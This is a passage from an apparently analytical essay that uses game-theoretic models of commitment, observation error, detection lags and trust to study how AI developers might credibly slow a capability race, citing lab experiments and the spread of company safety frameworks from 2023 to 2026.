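How much observation error weakens commitment depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise never helped A, so error removes no benefit. In the assurance game, mutual caution remains an equilibrium, but so does the mutual race that a clearly visible promise would have ruled out. That race requires B to be very sure that A will race. Suppose signals are wrong 10 per cent of the time and B initially sees just over a 10 per cent chance that A is Careful. After seeing a sign of caution, B will think A is more likely than not to be Careful, and will be Careful too. Bagwell's result is most damaging in games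 like his own, where A is always tempted to race and B would follow A's example.

### An equilibrium with occasional racing

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) point out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result also depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. If the error in Bagwell's example is 10 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which A is Careful 90 per cent of the time. B is always Careful after a sign of caution and Careful 37.5 per cent of the time after a sign of racing. A gets 4.875 on average, nearly as much as with perfect observation.

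Neither A nor B gains by changing strategy. When B sees a sign of racing, either A was Careful and B misread it (0.9 × 0.1), or A raced and B read it correctly (0.1 × 0.9). These are equally likely, so B does equally well by racing or being Careful. A also does equally well either way. If A is Careful, B is Careful with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.9375, and A expects 3 + 2 × 0.9375 = 4.875. If A races, B is Careful with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.4375, and A expects 4 + 2 × 0.4375 = 4.875.

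| Observation error (%) | How often A is Careful (%) | How often B is Careful after a sign of racing (%) | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 99 | 49 | 4.99 |
| 10 | 90 | 37.5 | 4.875 |
| 20 | 80 | 17 | 4.67 |
| 25 | 25 to 75 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Above 25 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium of the example and found that one with a high level of commitment exists as long as B reads A correctly at least three quarters of the time. Being Careful costs A 1, and B's caution is worth 2 to A. If B follows every sign it sees, A's caution raises the chance that B is Careful from *ε*, the observation error, to 1 − *ε*. A can therefore gain only if

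2 × (1 − 2*ε*) ≥ 1,

which means an error of at most 25 per cent.

The mutual race is still an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, A is Careful only 10 per cent of the time and gets 4.125. Van Damme and Hurkens combine two earlier theories of how players settle on one of several equilibria, and the combined theory selects the one that is best for A.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends this reply to games with any number of leaders and followers. Unless some payoffs happen to coincide, a game with a small observation error has an outcome close to at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation. But *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of markets where this fails, because the value of a commitment depends on prices that others set and can vary by any amount.

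The equilibrium is also unrealistic for a company. A has to race one time in ten to give B a reason to pay attention, and no board would adopt a policy of breaking its word at random. But B has that reason even if A does not randomise, as long as B is unsure what kind of company A is.

### Doubt about the developer that promises

In *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, Maggi (1999) adds this kind of doubt by giving the leader private information. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain why this doubt matters. A follower has a reason to heed what it sees only if it could learn something from it, which requires that the leader randomises or knows something about itself that the follower does not. They think that, in almost any real situation, it is too strong to assume that someone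 is completely certain about another's behaviour without having observed it.

Bagwell's example shows how much doubt is enough. Suppose B thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that A is reckless and will always race, a 15 per cent chance that A is conscientious and will always be Careful, and a 70 per cent chance that A is an ordinary developer with the payoffs above. The error is 10 per cent.

B should now believe what it sees. Even if B thinks that every ordinary developer races, a sign of caution is 61 per cent likely to be correct, and so is a sign of racing if B thinks that every ordinary developer is Careful. An ordinary A can therefore expect 4.8 if it binds itself and 4.2 if it races, so it binds itself. Nobody randomises, and the mutual race is no longer an equilibrium. This result holds whenever the chance that A is reckless and the chance that A is conscientious both exceed the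 observation error, provided that the error is below 25 per cent.

Bagwell's result is probably a poor prediction of how AI companies will respond to each other, because executives seldom know a rival's motives well enough to dismiss good evidence of what it has done. The result is more useful as a warning about a rival that has already made up its mind. A government convinced that a foreign developer will never slow down would treat every sign of restraint as a mistake or a trick, so the developer would get nothing in return for real restraint.

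### Seeing clearly or not at all

B may instead either see exactly what A has done, or see nothing and know that it has seen nothing. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse this case for two firms competing over output, where the leader doesn't know whether its rival can see. The leader commits to a large output if the chance that its rival sees is at least three quarters, but not if it is at most two thirds. Between those values, any equilibrium involves randomising.

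With Bagwell's payoffs, both cutoffs are one half. A would gain 1 by racing if B didn't see its choice and lose 1 if B did, so A binds itself if B sees its choice more than half the time. B is then Careful even when it sees nothing, because it can work out what A has done.

A promise can work without anyone randomising if the rival sees clearly 60 per cent of the time and sees nothing otherwise, but not if the rival always sees something and misreads it 1 per cent of the time. This favours evidence that leaves little room for interpretation. B's lawyers can read a signed contract and know what it requires, even if many other contracts remain confidential, whereas B can more easily explain away a newspaper report that A has slowed down.

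*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026) uses a similar kind of partial observation, but it models people who let AI agents deal with others on their behalf, not companies that develop AI. Strangers meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Some are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner but will defect if they expect the partner to. Nobody can tell the two types apart. Each person chooses between an unconstrained AI agent and a "moral" one that can only cooperate.

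In Ao and Wu's illustrative example, cooperation without AI agents requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. If everyone can see which agent a partner uses, some conditional cooperators adopt moral agents once they make up more than a sixth of the population. If people see a partner's agent only with probability *ρ*, the share they need rises to

1 / (6*ρ*),

or one third when *ρ* is one half. The formula applies when *ρ* is above one third. A constraint that the partner doesn't see still prevents its user from defecting, but it can't persuade the partner to cooperate.

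An imperfect constraint has the opposite effect. If a moral agent's constraint fails 10 per cent of the time and everyone knows this, the share needed falls slightly, from 16.7 to 15.5 per cent. Partners still trust the agent enough to cooperate, and its user can occasionally take advantage of them.

In this model, selfish people earn more by exploiting people who use moral agents, so conditional cooperators become rarer until nobody adopts a moral agent. This need not happen if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained agent, although other equilibria still favour selfish people.

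A small group of large companies doesn't evolve as a population does, so the long-run decline is weak evidence about them. The effects of unseen and imperfect constraints are more relevant. A developer that has bound itself has a strong reason to publicise that commitment, but also some reason to keep a small loophole.

### Paying to look

Even when B can find out exactly what A has done, it may have to pay for the information. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studies a follower that sees the leader's choice perfectly if it pays and sees nothing if it doesn't. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that commitment in this game loses all its value in every equilibrium where neither player randomises, however small the cost. If B is already certain what A will do, B won't pay to check. A then knows that B isn't checking, so it races.

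Randomising can restore the value of the promise here too. If looking lowers B's payoff by 0.1 in Bagwell's example, there is an equilibrium in which A is Careful 90 per cent of the time, and B looks half the time and otherwise trusts A. A gets the full 5 on average, because being Careful gives it 5, and racing gives it 4 when B looks and 6 when B doesn't, which also averages 5.

More generally, Morgan and Várdy (2013) find in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, including competition over output or prices, if the follower must give up a little of its payoff to see the leader's move, both players end up with the payoffs they would get if the follower could see nothing. But the leader's commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational and sometimes choose slightly worse options. The follower then has a reason to look, because it can no longer be certain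 what the leader has done.

The value of commitment also depends on what B would see. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy 2005) compares two kinds of competition. In a contest, the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader has made, but not how effective it was. Commitment is then worthless, because a follower that can predict the leader's effort has no reason to pay to see it. In a tournament, the follower can instead pay to see how effective the effort was, and commitment keeps its value if the cost of looking is low enough.

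For AI developers, this problem mostly concerns facts that are hard to establish, such as whether a rival has left a data centre idle. Companies already follow each other's public announcements for technical, commercial and strategic reasons, so learning about a published promise takes almost no extra effort. A can also spare B the cost of checking by paying for an independent check and publishing the result.

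### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The differences between payoffs were in the same proportions as in Bagwell's example, so the equilibria above apply. Half the students were leaders and half were followers, and they played five anonymous rounds with a different partner each round.

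In the versions with error, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips. Depending on the number, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The follower read the outside of the envelope and made a choice before opening it. Huck and Müller later ran a ten-round session with 22 more people. The instructions used neutral labels for the choices, which appear as Careful and Fast in the table below.

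| | Leaders who were Careful in the first round | Leaders who were Careful in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No error, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% error, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% error, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% error, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Most leaders began by racing when the error was 10 per cent, as Bagwell's theory predicts. But they became more likely to commit as they gained experience, whereas the theory predicts that they would learn not to. At the end, commitment was more common with a 1 per cent error than with none. Huck and Müller think that leaders who faced no error understood the game quickly, became bored and tried something different.

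Leaders learned to commit because followers believed the signs they saw, and raced less than 8 per cent of the time after a sign of caution. When signs are wrong 10 per cent of the time, a leader gains by committing if followers respond to signs of caution with caution more than 62.5 per cent of the time and race after signs of racing.

Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have reached van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The leaders' behaviour fits it, but the followers' fits less well. In the sessions with a 10 per cent error, followers were Careful after 10 of 84 signs of racing (12 per cent), whereas the equilibrium requires 37.5 per cent. Many of these choices came from early rounds, and the last round had too few signs of racing to test the prediction properly.

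The same two leaders raced in each of the last three rounds of the ten-round session. They had raced in almost every earlier round too, and said afterwards that racing seemed less risky. This looks more like a population with a few reckless leaders than one in which every leader randomises. With 2 such leaders among 11 and an error of 10 per cent, followers were right to believe a sign of racing.

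The experiment is good evidence that people don't reason their way into ignoring useful information. It is less informative about rivals who try to mislead each other. The students knew the exact error rate, and the errors came from a random draw. A developer has to guess how reliable its information is, and a rival that wants to race may be trying to make that information less reliable.

### A conditional promise under doubt and error

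In Bagwell's model, B is free to disregard what it sees, but a developer that has bound itself to respond to evidence has to respond. This helps the conditional promise work in the prisoner's dilemma, where A binds itself to match B's choice. Even if A thinks a sign that B is racing is probably an error, it has to respond as promised, so B can't count on A to dismiss the sign.

B still cannot be sure that A will keep its promise or read B's choice correctly. Let *p* be the chance that the promise is real, and suppose that A races if it is not. Let *q* be the chance that A reads B's choice correctly.

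If B is Careful, it gets 3 only if the promise is real and A reads B correctly. In every other case A races and B gets 0. B's expected payoff is therefore

3*pq*.

If B races, it gets 1 when A races too, and 4 when A keeps a real promise but mistakes B's racing for caution. The chance of that mistake is *p*(1 − *q*), and it is worth an extra 3 to B, so B expects

1 + 3*p*(1 − *q*).

Being Careful is at least as good for B if 3*pq* ≥ 1 + 3*p*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to

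*p*(6*q* − 3) ≥ 1.

| Chance that A reads B correctly (%) | Lowest chance that the promise is real for B to be Careful (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33 |
| 90 | 42 |
| 80 | 56 |
| 70 | 83 |
| 67 | 100 |
| Below 67 | No promise is enough |

Because trust and accuracy multiply each other, B may race when both fall modestly short. For example, B races if the promise is 60 per cent likely to be real and the developer making it reads B correctly 75 per cent of the time.

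More generally, let *g* be what a developer gains by racing and *v* what its rival's caution is worth to it. The condition is then

*p*(2*q* − 1) ≥ *g* / *v*.

The limit on error in van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium follows the same rule, where *p* is 1, *g* is 1 and *v* is 2. A needs better information when the lead is more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, *g* is 1 and *v* is 3. If the gain from racing were 2 instead of 1, B would need to think the promise at least 67 per cent likely to be real, even if A never made a mistake.

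### Who suffers from misreading

When the promise works, A's mistakes hurt B. Suppose B fully trusts A and A reads B correctly 80 per cent of the time. B is Careful, but one time in five A wrongly concludes that B is racing and races in response. B's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.4. A's rises from 3 to 3.2, because it gets 4 whenever it races by mistake.

Once A's information is accurate enough to keep B Careful, A therefore has little reason to improve it. But B gains 0.3 each time A's accuracy improves by ten percentage points, so an honest unbound developer should welcome inspectors and even be willing to pay for them. It would also want somebody other than A to decide what the evidence shows, because A may be tempted to claim that it saw signs of racing when it didn't.

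A's two possible mistakes do different kinds of harm. Let *α* be the chance that A mistakes caution for racing, and *β* the chance that it mistakes racing for caution. Being Careful pays B if

3*p*(1 − *α* − *β*) ≥ 1,

so both errors weaken the incentive equally. But if B is in fact Careful, only the first does any damage. If *p* is 1, *α* is 20 per cent and *β* is zero, B gets 2.4 and A races one time in five. If the figures are the other way round, B has the same reason to be Careful, gets the full 3, and nobody races. When the two errors trade off evenly, A's promise should therefore require strong evidence before A returns to racing. A developer that cares only about its own payoff would prefer the opposite, so B should look closely at the standard of proof in any conditional promise.

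Errors also complicate the exchange of precautions in ten small steps described earlier, because each step gives A another chance to misread B. If A misses each of B's steps 5 per cent of the time, the exchange succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. If B excuses one failure, the success rate rises to 91 per cent, but A can then deliberately skip a step without being caught.

### How evidence changes a rival's trust

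The chance *p* depends on what B thought of A beforehand as well as on the evidence. Suppose an auditor examines A's promise and is right 90 per cent of the time about whether it is real. If B initially thought the promise 20 per cent likely to be real, a favourable report raises *p* to 69 per cent, which is enough for B to be Careful if A reads B correctly 80 per cent of the time. If B started at 5 per cent, the same report raises *p* only to 32 per cent, and B races.

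So the same audit can persuade one rival but not another. In this example, B's initial *p* must be about 12 per cent or more for one report to persuade it. A developer that has gone back on earlier promises needs better evidence to earn the same trust. Two independent reports would persuade even the rival that started at 5 per cent, raising *p* to 81 per cent. But if both auditors relied on the same records from A, the second report would add much less.

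### Contracts that change in secret

B may read A's promise correctly and still be wrong about it later because A has secretly changed the terms. In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), the economist Michael Katz examined a more basic version of this problem, whether contracts that outsiders cannot observe can serve as commitments.

If B never sees a contract, its choice can't depend on what the contract requires. If A is always tempted to race, it then has no reason to sign a contract that stops it. In the formula above, an invisible contract is like a reading that is right half the time, so 2*q* − 1 is zero and A gains nothing from binding itself. However, Ao and Wu cite work by Fershtman and colleagues, also from 1991, which showed that people who delegate decisions to agents under publicly observable contracts can sustain cooperation that would otherwise fail.

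A public contract can lose its effect if the parties can change it in private. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, A promises to match B's choice and agrees to pay a charity 3 if it breaks its promise. B sees the contract and irreversibly cancels its next training run. Without the penalty, A would now gain 1 by racing. The charity will get nothing if A keeps its promise, so A and the charity would each be better off by 0.5 if A paid the charity 0.5 to release it from the contract. If B foresees this private deal, it won't trust the contract, however large the penalty.

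Secret changes are less of a problem in the assurance game, where A has no reason to pay to get out of its commitment once B is Careful.

If A is still tempted to race, it should owe the penalty to someone who would lose more from its racing than A would gain. B would lose 3, so A could not profitably pay B to waive the penalty, but antitrust law is an obstacle to such a contract between rivals. The parties could instead give an outside body the power to veto changes. A public official is better suited to this than a charity, because an official who took money to release a developer from its undertakings would be committing a crime. OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California have this advantage, although the officials could still agree to weaken them for other reasons.

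The notice period suggested earlier for promises of caution would also make a private deal less valuable to A, provided the period starts only when the parties publish the amendment.

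## Late detection and doubt about whether a rival will ever stop

Even a rival that never misreads a signal may learn of a commitment too late to respond to it. The developer making the commitment may also doubt that its rival would ever respond. Fudenberg and Koh model both problems in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms watch each other during the race and each decides when to stop, whereas developers in Gan's model fix their research effort at the start.

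### How far two watchful firms go

Each firm's technology improves at the same constant rate until the firm stops developing it, and the firm cannot restart. A firm's profit at any moment rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently wipe out both firms' profits. The hazard rate of disaster, *λ*, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

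Suppose one firm has stopped with its technology at level *s*, and the other has reached level *t*. By developing a little longer, the second firm raises all its future profits by some proportion, but it also puts all of them at risk. Let *G*(*t*, *s*) be the rate of that proportional gain. The firm should carry on only while

*G*(*t*, *s*) > *λ*(*t*).

If the firms see each other's decisions at once, this rule caps the race at the level where *G*(*t*, *t*) falls to *λ*(*t*). If A stops there, B sees this, has no reason to go further alone, and stops too. If A carried on, it could at best hope that B would stay where it was, and even then the extra profit would not be worth the danger. No equilibrium therefore takes the technology past this level. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, since each can expect the others to stop when it does.

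The floor is the level at which a monopolist would stop, where *G*(*t*, 0) falls to *λ*(*t*). Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's gain from further development. The last firm to stop therefore gains at least as much from continuing as a monopolist would, so it goes at least as far.

In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market. Suppose a unit of technology takes a year to develop, development makes the market grow at 30 per cent a year, and a firm that is level with its rival gains another 50 per cent a year by taking the rival's customers. The hazard of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40 per cent a year. The chances of disaster below follow from adding up this hazard over time.

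| | Years until development stops | Chance of disaster by then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm always has half the market | 1.0 | 22 |
| Floor, where a monopolist would stop | 1.9 | 44 |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78 |

With these numbers there is an equilibrium in which both firms go to the ceiling. Perfect monitoring guarantees that the firms would eventually stop, but a disaster will probably come first. The firms count only their own profits, and they carry on until the danger outweighs the growth in those profits. In a fast-growing industry, the danger can get very high before they stop.

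In other equilibria, the firms stop at different times, both before the ceiling. The firm that stops first has the weaker technology and earns less than its rival. It may still choose to stop first, because stopping earlier can lead its rival to stop earlier too.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that when one firm stops, the other learns of it only after a random detection lag. News arrives at rate *ω*, so the average lag is 1/*ω*. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

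To isolate the effect of the lag, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler case. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own technology improves and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival's does. The hazard of disaster, *λ*, is constant and greater than *α*, so without the lag both firms would stop immediately. In their illustration, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25, *λ* is 1 and the discount rate *r* is 0.1. If time is in years, a race would last one year on average before disaster struck. These numbers break the paper's stated assumption that *r* is greater than *α* − *β*, but the payoffs stay finite because the hazard is so high.

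The table gives the value of a firm's future profits as a multiple of its current annual profit. The last two rows assume an average lag of two years, so *ω* is 0.5.

| What happens | Value to the firm | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) | 0.7 |
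| The firm stops and its rival follows on hearing the news | (*r* + *ω*) / [*r*(*r* + *ω* + *λ* + *β*)] | 3.2 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races until it hears the news | (*r* + *ω*) / [*r*(*r* + *ω* + *λ* − *α*)] | 5.5 |

A firm that stops first suffers twice during the lag. Its rival takes some of its business, and the danger continues. If news travels slowly enough, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, and an endless race sustains itself because neither firm gains by stopping alone. This happens if

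*ω* < *rα* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*).

In the example, the limit is one fifteenth, so the average lag would have to be longer than 15 years. A smaller hazard shortens this minimum lag, because the firms lose less by racing. But the firms want to stop only if the hazard is greater than *α*, so with these values of *r*, *α* and *β* the lag would always have to exceed five years. Slow detection alone therefore seems unlikely to keep two such firms racing forever if each is sure that the other would stop in response.

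When news travels faster than the limit, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. They may still stop late, because each wants to stop second. The firm that holds out improves its technology while its rival stands still, then stops when it hears the news. With fast news, the advantage of holding out is worth about

(*α* + *β*) / (*rω*),

or 7.5 times annual profit for each year of average lag. Meanwhile, each year in which both firms hold out costs each of them (*λ* − *α* + *β*)/*r*, which is also 7.5 times annual profit. Waiting much longer than one detection lag therefore costs more than it could gain. If the average lag is a month, the race should overrun by something like a month or two.

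Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general version of this result. If news arrives fast enough, the technology passes the ceiling by an expected amount of order 1/*ω*, so halving a short lag roughly halves the upper bound on the expected overrun. The proof requires that a racing rival always reduces the profits of a firm that has stopped, and that both this loss and the hazard are bounded.

### A rival that may never stop

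The picture changes if a firm is unsure that its rival would follow. Suppose each firm is an ordinary one, with the payoffs above, with probability *p*. Otherwise it is a firm that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy". Fudenberg and Koh described *p* as trust in the July 2026 version of the paper and as perceived rationality in the August version. With an average lag of two years, an ordinary firm faces these payoffs:

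| | Rival also stops now | Rival waits for news | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 10 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Race until news arrives that the rival has stopped | 5.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A firm that stops loses about 0.44 if its rival never stops. Whether the firm should take that risk depends on what it expects an ordinary rival to do.

Suppose the two firms expect each other to stop today. By stopping, a firm gets 10 instead of 5.5 if its rival is ordinary. It should therefore stop if the odds that the rival is ordinary, *p*/(1 − *p*), are at least

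0.44 / (10 − 5.45) ≈ 0.096,

which makes *p* about 9 per cent. If an ordinary rival would wait for news instead, a firm that stops gets only 3.2 instead of 1.2. It needs odds of at least

0.44 / (3.24 − 1.18) ≈ 0.21,

or a *p* of about 17 per cent. These two thresholds produce three regions:

| Trust | Chance that the rival is ordinary (%) | What ordinary firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 9 | Race forever in every equilibrium |
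| Intermediate | 9 to 17 | Stop at once in one equilibrium, race forever in another |
| High | Above 17 | Can no longer both be certain to race forever |

In the high region, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and other equilibria involve some delay. The chance that two ordinary firms race forever is at most the square of the higher threshold divided by the actual odds. If *p* is 50 per cent, the odds are 1 and the limit is 0.21², or about 4 per cent.

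The word "high" is misleading, however. The thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race, and they describe only how ordinary firms behave. A single firm that never stops makes disaster certain, even if the other is willing to stop. If each firm has a 17 per cent chance of being ordinary, the chance that both are is only 3 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one firm never stops.

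### Why faster news can make stopping harder

Faster news has opposite effects on the two thresholds. It makes stopping first more attractive, because an ordinary rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for proof cheaper, so a firm has less reason to stop at the same time as its rival. The formulas from Fudenberg and Koh give the following thresholds for *p*:

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together (%) | Trust needed to stop first (%) |
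|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7 | 30 |
| 2 years | 9 | 17 |
| 1 year | 12 | 11 |
| 6 months | 18 | 8 |
| 1 month | 52 | 5 |

Two firms that each think the other has an 8.3 per cent chance of being ordinary can stop together when the detection lag is four years, because neither wants to wait that long for proof. If better monitoring cuts the lag to two years, waiting becomes tempting enough to prevent the joint stop, but the other firm would still follow too slowly for either to stop first. Every equilibrium is then an endless race, and this remains true until the lag falls to about seven months. Below that, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, so an endless race is no longer certain.

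Better monitoring makes stopping possible again. When detection takes six months, the firms still cannot rely on stopping together, but one can stop first and the other can follow. But the guarantee of stopping is weak this close to the threshold. When the chance of facing an ordinary rival is 8.3 per cent, two ordinary firms may still race forever up to 90 per cent of the time.

If companies have agreed to begin a pause on a fixed date and each can watch the other's data centres in real time, each may put off its own pause until it sees the other's begin. They could avoid this by agreeing who goes first. They could also penalise missing the date, so that neither gains by waiting for proof.

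### When only one stop is final

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can never restart, which gives both firms a perfect commitment device. They argue that rebuilding teams and infrastructure could be expensive enough to make stopping practically final. But this argument fits closing a research programme better than a six-month pause.

Suppose instead that only A can stop for good, while B can stop and restart as it likes. Fudenberg and Koh don't prove what happens in this case, but their payoffs suggest that A's power to bind itself is enough to make both stop for good in the simple example, where the hazard is always greater than *α*. Once B knows that A has stopped for good, it does best to stop too. It also has no reason to restart, because further development would still add less to its profits than it would put at risk.

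If both firms could resume after stopping, racing forever would be an equilibrium even if each learned immediately when the other stopped. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens gains nothing by pausing, because the rival would keep the danger going. A permanent stop by A breaks this equilibrium because it changes what B does next. Similarly, in the assurance game, one believable promise was enough to make both firms cautious.

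A permanent stop by A is much less useful below the ceiling, because B would continue until its own gains no longer justified the danger. A would have given up its position for only a partial response from B. A permanent stop would also be a mistake if safety research later made development much safer, because B could then restart and A could not.

In the model, the firm that never stops most closely resembles an unbound rival, but the two are different. An unbound developer does what is in its interest at the time, and if it sees the danger as A does, stopping will be in its interest once A has stopped. A developer that puts the hazard at 0.3 instead of 1 would continue, since its profits grow at 0.5. A developer might also continue if its contracts for computing power would bankrupt it if it stopped. A therefore needs to know how B sees the danger and what stopping would cost B, and can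 infer a little about either from B's inability to make promises.

A rival that sees little danger could also pretend to stop. If B halts and A responds by closing its programme for good, B can restart with nobody to compete against. So if B can restart, A should at first respond with a reversible pause, and make it permanent only when it has good evidence about what B will do.

Which firm needs to be visible depends on what A has promised. If A plans to stop for good, B must be able to see that A has stopped. If B took a month on average to detect this, A would need only a 5 per cent chance that B is ordinary to make stopping first worthwhile. It wouldn't matter how hard B was to observe, because A could no longer respond. If B could never detect A's stop, stopping first wouldn't be worthwhile however likely B was to be ordinary. These conclusions extend the model to firms with different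 lags, a case Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse. If A's promise is conditional, A must be able to see what B does.

Doubt may also be one-sided. Suppose everyone is sure that A would follow if B stopped, but A is unsure about B. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, an ordinary B gets 3.2 by stopping first and 1.2 from an endless race, so it prefers to stop first however little A trusts it. A's reputation for keeping its word can therefore lead a willing rival to stop, though it has no effect on a rival that never stops.

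### Secret progress by firms that can restart

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let both firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, so firms that keep pace with it face no danger. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, technology that is already ahead of safety knowledge remains dangerous during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

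Companies often have more advanced models internally than they have released. One version of the model therefore keeps new technology hidden for a fixed period *L*, after which the firm deploys it and begins to profit from it. Each firm keeps pace with safety until it sees that its rival has gone faster, and then races forever. A firm that breaks the agreement can run at full speed for the whole period before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of

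*L* × (1 − *g*),

which its rival can never close if both race from then on.

Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, as before, while *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3. Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the longest period of secrecy that the agreement can survive:

| Hazard a year | Longest period of secrecy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None, since the firms would race even with instant news |
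| 0.15 | 1.2 years |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

Disclosure therefore matters most at intermediate levels of danger. When the danger is low, each firm prefers to race even if it knows exactly what the other is doing, and when it is high, developing no faster than safety allows is in each firm's interest even without disclosure. Disclosure makes a slower pace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is still an equilibrium even where an agreement can hold.

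Shorter lags never make an agreement harder to sustain in this model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* they sometimes do. Both firms are already keeping pace when the agreement here starts, so neither is waiting for the other to go first, and a shorter lag only brings forward the response to a breach.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators such as METR. The benefit is limited if only A does this, because B can still speed up unnoticed, and B's temptation to do so depends on how soon A would find out. This too is an inference, since the hidden period in the model is the same for both firms. It suggests that a developer that has let evaluators in should press its rivals to do the same before relying on an agreement about pace.

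### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Evidence that a rival has kept to an agreed pace is different from evidence of its capability. In *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose their precautions once, more information about capability raises the average chance of disaster, though the effect varies from race to race.

In the earlier example with two teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half if neither knows anyone's capability. If capabilities are public, the leader can raise its safety level only to the size of its lead, because above that its rival could overtake it by taking no precautions. Publishing capabilities therefore makes the winner safer if the lead is greater than one half and less safe if it is smaller. The lead is greater than one half in only a quarter of races and averages one third, so publishing capabilities increases the danger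 on average.

According to Fudenberg and Koh, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) examines how incomplete information about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety. In a race where each side chooses once, information about a rival can change only how hard a side competes. If firms can keep adjusting their speed, they can also use information to respond when a rival breaks an agreement, and the prospect of that response can deter the breach.

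A report that a rival's unreleased model is almost level with firm A's own might reassure A that the rival has kept to the agreed pace, but the same report might alarm A into cutting its safety tests short. If two firms start level, an evaluator could avoid some of this danger by reporting only whether each has stayed within the agreed limit and keeping the models' test scores private.

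## What rivals did after developers bound themselves, 2023 to 2026

Once one developer has bound itself to caution, its rivals should keep racing if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, follow its example if it is an assurance game, and race with more confidence if it is chicken. AI companies' behavior between 2023 and 2026 is therefore some evidence of which game they are playing. But two companies may become more careful in the same month because the same accident alarmed both or a government asked both to. A rival's cautious step shows the influence of a commitment only if the rival knew of the commitment, gave something up, and probably would not have done so otherwise.

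### Safety frameworks and the Seoul deadline

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, including the promise to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. Nobody outside the company could enforce the policy. OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework three months later. Like Anthropic, OpenAI defined levels of dangerous capability and tied precautions to each. It also said it would stop developing any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024.

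Both companies may have been imitating Anthropic, but they also had other reasons to publish. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, and OpenAI replied that it was already writing one. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been promoting this kind of policy and had advised Anthropic on its version. Anthropic may simply have been the first to adopt an idea that was already spreading.

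At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a deadline set by governments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Four more companies joined them later. Twelve of the twenty published a framework in time for Stelling and colleagues to score it in 2025. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to produce it.

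Two companies published frameworks after Anthropic in the eight months before the Seoul summit, and nine more did in the nine months after it. Most of the nine published within weeks of the deadline, including Meta, which published a week before the Paris summit. If Anthropic's example had been the main cause, the companies would have had no reason to publish around a date that governments had chosen. The example probably influenced the content of the frameworks more than the companies' decisions to publish them.

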